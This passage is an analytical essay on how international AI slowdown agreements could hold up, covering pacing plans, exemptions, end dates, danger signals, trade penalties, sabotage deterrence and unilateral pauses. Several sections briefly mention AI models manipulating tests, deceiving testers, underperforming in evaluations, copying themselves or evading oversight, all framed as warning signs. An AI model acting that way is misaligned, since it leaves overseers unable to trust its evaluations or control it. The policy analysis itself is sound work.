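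Civilian nuclear aid has sometimes brought countries closer to a bomb. India, which never joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues that such aid has made recipients more likely to pursue weapons, because it gives them trained people and useful materials. The bargain also weakened somewhat in 2008, when the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India even though it had stayed outside the treaty and kept its weapons. Countries have less reason to accept the treaty's limits if they expect to get its benefits eventually without doing so.

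AI is harder to divide into peaceful and dangerous parts. A model that can help design drugs may also help design biological weapons, and one that writes software can help build its own successor. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing AI technology makes a race more likely, because it gives a country that was too far behind to compete a chance of winning. Gan's model of a monitored pause suggests that if the leader shared its computing power equally, a follower that cheated could catch up too quickly for the pause to hold at the baseline monitoring cost.

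The form of sharing can reduce this risk. Russia supplies fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor and takes the spent fuel back, so Iran gets electricity without keeping the plutonium. An AI provider could similarly keep a model on its own computers and sell only access to it. Dennis and colleagues add that cloud companies could check what kind of work customers were doing, to make sure they were not training dangerous models. These controls would be imperfect, since a customer might use a model's answers to train an imitation of it. Finished products such as medicines would give a cheat the least help. Money falls in between. A government could spend it on a secret project, but that would be difficult if the parties tracked every new chip.

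Delivering benefits in stages also limits how much a country can gain by cheating. In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. It would receive the reactors' key nuclear parts only after inspectors had confirmed its compliance. The agreement broke down in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium. North Korea left the NPT the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. It had received several years of fuel oil but never got the reactors.

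## Slower progress, review dates and penalties as alternatives to a fixed ban

Parties can also make restraint easier to sustain without paying one another. They can choose limits that require them to give up less, end the limits before the temptation to break them grows too strong, or reduce the gain from breaking them.

### Letting AI advance slowly

Two rivals give up less by slowing AI progress than by halting it, and Fudenberg and Koh's models show when that makes them prefer slowing down to racing. The most detailed proposal for slower progress is Plan A, a scenario in *AI 2040* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI.

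In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, and set a ceiling on how capable AI may become. They then raise the ceiling together, at the same rate, and let the whole world use the resulting systems. Around 2035, when AI matches the most brilliant humans, they pause and use those systems to work on safety until 2040, when they resume development towards superintelligence.

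Slowing AI progress would give up little by ordinary standards. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview about the plan, describes a slowdown in which the economy still roughly doubles every year, although only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. If growth were much slower, a slowdown would still give up less than a pause, but governments would have fewer gains to show for complying.

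Fast growth could itself endanger the agreement. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, points out that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. That prospect might lead China to break the agreement early, as in Powell's account of shifting power. Plan A would confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor, but monitoring alone would not keep the two economies level.

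A speed limit is also harder to check than a ban, because inspectors have to judge whether a permitted training run has produced a system above the ceiling, whereas under a ban any large run is a violation. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside laboratory and data-centre staff could make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. Such inspections would catch an unapproved run more easily than an approved run that produced a more capable system than its developer admitted.

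The AI Futures Project's Plan A would also make all AI research public, so that no party gained a lead from secret ideas. In an online discussion of the plan, one critic objected that researchers would probably publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted to restrict such research to people with security clearances, and to place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant replied that both governments would then know the method and could each use it in secret. Plan A tries to slow the search for better algorithms, but such a discovery would be unsafe whether it was published or kept secret.

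### Exempting medicine and other narrow systems

An agreement could also reduce what people lose by waiting if it exempted work that does not advance the frontier. The broadest exemption would cover existing AI. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* notes that people could keep using it during a pause on training. The parties could go further and allow new systems for particular purposes, such as predicting protein shapes or reading medical scans.

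In Gan's model of a monitored pause, the waiting cost is 0.2 and the agreement is possible until month 19. If exemptions halved that cost, the agreement would be possible until about month 26 under the same formula. But inspectors would have to check the exempt projects too, and the gain would disappear if this raised the cost of monitoring by more than about 28%.

Exemptions are difficult to define without letting developers use them to advance the frontier. Defining one by purpose works poorly because a company could describe a general model as medical if it planned to use the model for drug research. Defining one by the kind of system is hardly better. Scholefield and colleagues report that experts consider a model's architecture hard to quantify and know of no objective or standardised way to measure its training data. Testing a finished model's capabilities comes too late to prevent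 its creation, and the model may perform worse in tests than it could in use.

The amount of computing is easier to measure. Many specialised scientific models need thousands of times less computing than a frontier model, so a general limit on training would not affect them, and no one would have to define medicine. But much of AI's future medical value may come from general systems that can read the literature, plan experiments and write code, which are the systems a pause is meant to stop. A small model can also be dangerous, for example if it helps to design a pathogen.

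Exemptions leave a state with chips that it could quickly turn to forbidden work. The parties could reduce this risk by keeping exempt projects in inspected data centres. Pressure to widen the exemptions would also grow as AI became more valuable. An exemption for national security would be the most damaging, because it would allow the military advances that make up much of what a state could gain by breaking the agreement.

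### Setting an end date

A time limit caps the total loss from waiting, and it may end the agreement before the gain from breaking it becomes too large. Plan A assumes a long agreement would probably fail. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. The plan also accounts for hidden chips. Its forecasters estimate that a state that hid 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

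Eleven years is still a long time. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapse each year would have a 57% chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040. If the yearly chance of collapse started at 5% and rose by two percentage points a year, the agreement would have only a 16% chance of lasting that long. Even if the yearly chance stayed at 5%, the agreement would have only an 8% chance of lasting fifty years.

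Some critics would prefer to stop for much longer. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the forecasters call a complete and permanent pause Plan S and see its durability as a weakness. In the online discussion, the AI Futures Project nevertheless called Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. Another contributor suggested limiting the supply of computing power while letting research on algorithms continue, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years.

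A known end date can weaken an agreement before it arrives. A party that cheats in the final year has no future cooperation to lose. If the parties expect cheating that year, they have less reason to comply the year before, which can lead the agreement to unravel back to its start. The prospect of renewal can prevent this. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 2 a year to each party, each year after a collapse is worth 1, and cheating brings a one-off gain of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a party in the last year of a ten-year agreement should comply if it sees at least a 17% chance of renewal for another ten years, provided that the second term would hold. If the gain from cheating has grown to 4, the chance must be at least 68%. If the gain is above about 5.9, even certain renewal is not enough.

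A shared reward at the end would also help. In these examples, a reward worth 1.11 to each party in the year after the agreement ends would offset a gain of 1 from cheating. Plan A offers a similar reward, since a party that complies until 2040 can take part in a joint and safer restart. In the growing-pot experiments, an equal split at the end kept players cooperating, which supports this approach.

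An approaching end date weakens the punishment for cheating, but it may also reduce the gain, because a secret programme has less time to catch up before everyone restarts, as in Gan's model.

Arms control gives mixed evidence about which effect is stronger. The first START treaty expired in December 2009 without a rush to build weapons, and its successor, New START, took effect just over a year later. Russia suspended New START three years before it was due to end, but it did so because of the war in Ukraine. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows another way that end dates can do harm. President Trump took the United States out of it in 2018, partly because he objected to what Iran could do after some of the limits expired, rather than to what it could gain by cheating just before then.

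Regular reviews avoid a single final date, but it matters what happens to the limits when the parties disagree. If the limits lapse unless every party renews them, any party can end them by refusing, while if they continue until the parties agree to lift them, a pause might last longer than it should. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that any pause would become an AI winter, because rapid progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that humanity would stop for an extremely long time, since people would not forget such a valuable technology. Companies could struggle to raise money after a long pause, but AI's value would also give investors a reason to return.

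An agreement that limits computing power needs reviews anyway, because better algorithms let developers do more within a fixed limit. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal to review such limits at least once a year and another to review them as often as every couple of months. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, then a year after a review, developers could achieve within the limit what would have taken 2.8 times as much computing at the time of the review. After two months, the figure would be 1.2 times.

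### Slowing down when danger signs appear

The parties could also agree in advance on signs of danger and slow down only when those signs appear. They would then give up the benefits of faster progress only when there was a visible reason to do so. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that negotiating when to slow down is more realistic than negotiating a permanent limit on the pace of development. The two governments disagree about surveillance, censorship and military AI, but neither would benefit from losing control of a system that could copy itself or evade oversight.

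Wagman's warning signs include AI doing more AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual increases in computing. If AI was approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified work before AI reached that capability.

Signs that are clear in a treaty may be ambiguous in a laboratory. A developer could call a model's attempt to deceive its testers a software fault, and a government that was ahead in AI would have reason to agree. The more valuable AI became, the more a party would gain by denying that the signs had appeared. Parties that waited for the signs might also slow down too late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that have already passed the safety threshold may race even though they would have gained by pacing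 earlier.

One remedy is to let someone else decide. Scholefield and colleagues propose a network of government AI safety institutes with the authority to pause development if its risks are unacceptable. They acknowledge that the science of testing for dangerous abilities is still immature. They also report a suggestion to first identify evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether a model lets non-experts do dangerous biological work, and then work backwards from it to design tests.

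The parties could instead require developers to show that a system is safe before continuing. This would remove the advantage of denying ambiguous evidence, because doubt would lead to a pause. But if nobody could yet provide convincing evidence of safety, the agreement would pause development from the first day, causing the losses from waiting that it was meant to avoid.

### Threatening trade restrictions

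Penalties make a breach worse for the violator but don't change what a party loses by waiting. Wagman doubts that the United States and China will come to trust each other, but argues that compliance can be rational without trust if cheating is detectable and the consequences are severe enough. If inspectors have a 60% chance of detecting a breach, a penalty has to be worth at least 1.7 times the breakout prize to deter it on its own, and at least 3.3 times if the chance is 30%.

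Wagman has worked on a system of this kind, as chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere warier of dealing with those countries. This gives the listed countries a reason to improve their controls, whether or not they trust other countries.

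In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. The obvious means is to restrict advanced chips, which would leave China with less to gain from refusing an agreement and racing, and would slow a breakout if China joined and then cheated.

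How well a trade penalty works over time depends on whether it grows. The table uses the repeated agreement from earlier, in which complying is worth 2 a year and a collapse reduces that to 1. It shows the discount factor needed for compliance if a party that cheats also suffers a penalty every year afterwards.

| Payoff in the year of cheating | No penalty | Fixed penalty of 4 a year | Penalty that starts at 4 and grows with the payoff to cheating |
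|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 21 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 41 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Cutting a country off from AI products and chips would be a growing penalty, but it would grow only with AI's commercial value, as would the offer of market access.

China may be able to withstand the threat or retaliate. It is developing its own chips, and each new restriction gives it another reason to do so. It also dominates the processing of rare earths, which manufacturers elsewhere need, and it tightened its export controls on them in 2025. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so threatening to continue the same restrictions adds no pressure.

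American negotiators could partly address this by offering to ease existing chip restrictions in return for verified pacing. China would then lose something new if it cheated. But more chips would also make China a stronger rival, which shortens the response window in Gan's model. Under Plan A, the extra chips would go only to data centres that the United States could inspect, which would make them harder to misuse, though China could still seize them if it openly left the agreement.

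### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also deter a breakout by threatening to disable the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they expect a state that tried to dominate the world through AI to face sabotage from its rivals, ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading states. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a related idea called "mutually assured compute destruction".

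Sabotage reduces the chance that a breach will bring a decisive advantage. In the earlier example of a decisive lead worth 10 a year, cheating is worthwhile for even the most patient party if it has more than a one-in-nine chance of securing that lead. If the chance would be 20% without sabotage, rivals have to be able to stop at least 44% of attempts to deter cheating. They have to be able to stop at least 74% if the lead is worth 20 a year, and 87% if it is worth 40. A less patient party would be harder to deter.

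Rivals would also become more willing to strike as the lead became more valuable, because they would lose more if they allowed it. That makes the threat more credible over time, whereas a government may hesitate to keep up trade restrictions that hurt its own firms. But rivals can only sabotage a project they can find, and the small hidden sites that inspectors are likely to miss are also hard to attack.

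Mistakes could be disastrous, because a state might attack a data centre that was complying with the agreement, or the victim might respond with military force, and both states would probably have nuclear weapons. Advocates can reply that sabotage only has to delay a project and that covert interference can stop well short of war. Inspections would also reduce the risk of mistakes by showing each side that the other's known data centres were doing permitted work. This suggests that threatening sabotage works better as a last resort for enforcing an agreement than as a substitute for one.

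### Pausing first

An agreement needs someone to move first, and a company might do so by pausing alone for a limited time. In autumn 2026, Alexander argued against a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", in which companies stop regardless of what their rivals do and worried employees resign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disputes his arguments but notes that Alexander still supports a global pause. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a later reply in which Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the companies most concerned about safety second.

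If both fail, Alexander wants to keep open what he calls plan C, in which careful companies would build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they could, then spend their lead making it safe before releasing it. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this amounts to the same thing as openly seeking dominance, since under both plans, people who think they are the good side should accelerate.

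Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks that Alexander's objections fail against a better kind of unilateral pause. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In his version, a leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if others do not follow. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals.

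The payoffs used earlier for year one show why the time limit matters. Mutual restraint is worth 10 a year, a race 6, advancing alone 13 and being left behind 0. A company that pauses for three months loses 1.5 if nobody joins. If the others join, each party gains 4 a year, or 8 over two years, so the pause is worth trying if it has at least a 19% chance of success. If the company would also lose 1 a year for two years after a failed attempt, because it had given up its lead, the chance must be at least 35%. A rival that advanced during the pause would gain only 0.75 more than by joining, and would then lose the benefits of mutual restraint.

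In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, the economics writer Nicholas Decker defends Alexander's side. He argues that safety measures are expensive and that companies need a lead to afford them. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. A short trial reduces the loss of that lead but doesn't eliminate it. The loss also grows as AI advances faster, because more progress happens in three months.

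Alexander's alternative is to seek promises to pause if others do. Irving argues that such promises aren't necessarily easier to get than an actual pause, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. Irving's own plan has the same problem, since the company must decide whether its rivals have really followed. It could at least announce in advance a date on which it would resume unless its rivals had accepted inspections.

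Irving says in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* that agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, could probably slow AI down, but that the company heads want to take only steps that others take too. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November came closer to this plan than anything before it, although Anthropic did not make the delay's length depend on what its rivals did.

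The same idea could apply to countries. *America First* asks whether the United States could pace AI alone, given its lead over China. A limited American pause would risk part of that lead, not all of it. It would persuade China only if China could verify it and expected the agreement that followed to offer something better than second place.

### Which terms survive growing value

Terms that reduce what parties give up by waiting work best when AI's civilian uses are growing, while growth in its military uses makes it more important to reduce what a party could gain by breaking the agreement.

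| Term | If civilian value grows | If military value grows |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Holds up well, because the parties collect part of the growth | Weakens if a short secret advance could be decisive |
| Exemptions | Help more, but more developers try to use them | Do little, unless they cover military work and make matters worse |
| End date | Helps if the agreement is short | Weakens as the date approaches, unless renewal or a shared reward is likely |
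| Danger signs | Weaken if developers can deny them | Weaken if governments can deny them |
| Trade penalties | Grow too, if they cover AI products and chips | Fall behind |
| Threatened sabotage | Changes little | Becomes more credible, but also more dangerous |
| Conditional first pause | Costs more for each month of delay | Costs more, and may be too risky for a state without a secure lead |

None of the listed terms handles rapid growth in AI's military value by itself. Pacing comes closest to handling growth in its civilian value. It can also support the other terms, because a country that is still gaining from AI has more to lose if its trading partners cut it off. The combination still depends on finding a breach in time, so inspectors would need to be in place before the ceiling rose far, while a secret programme still had a long way to go.
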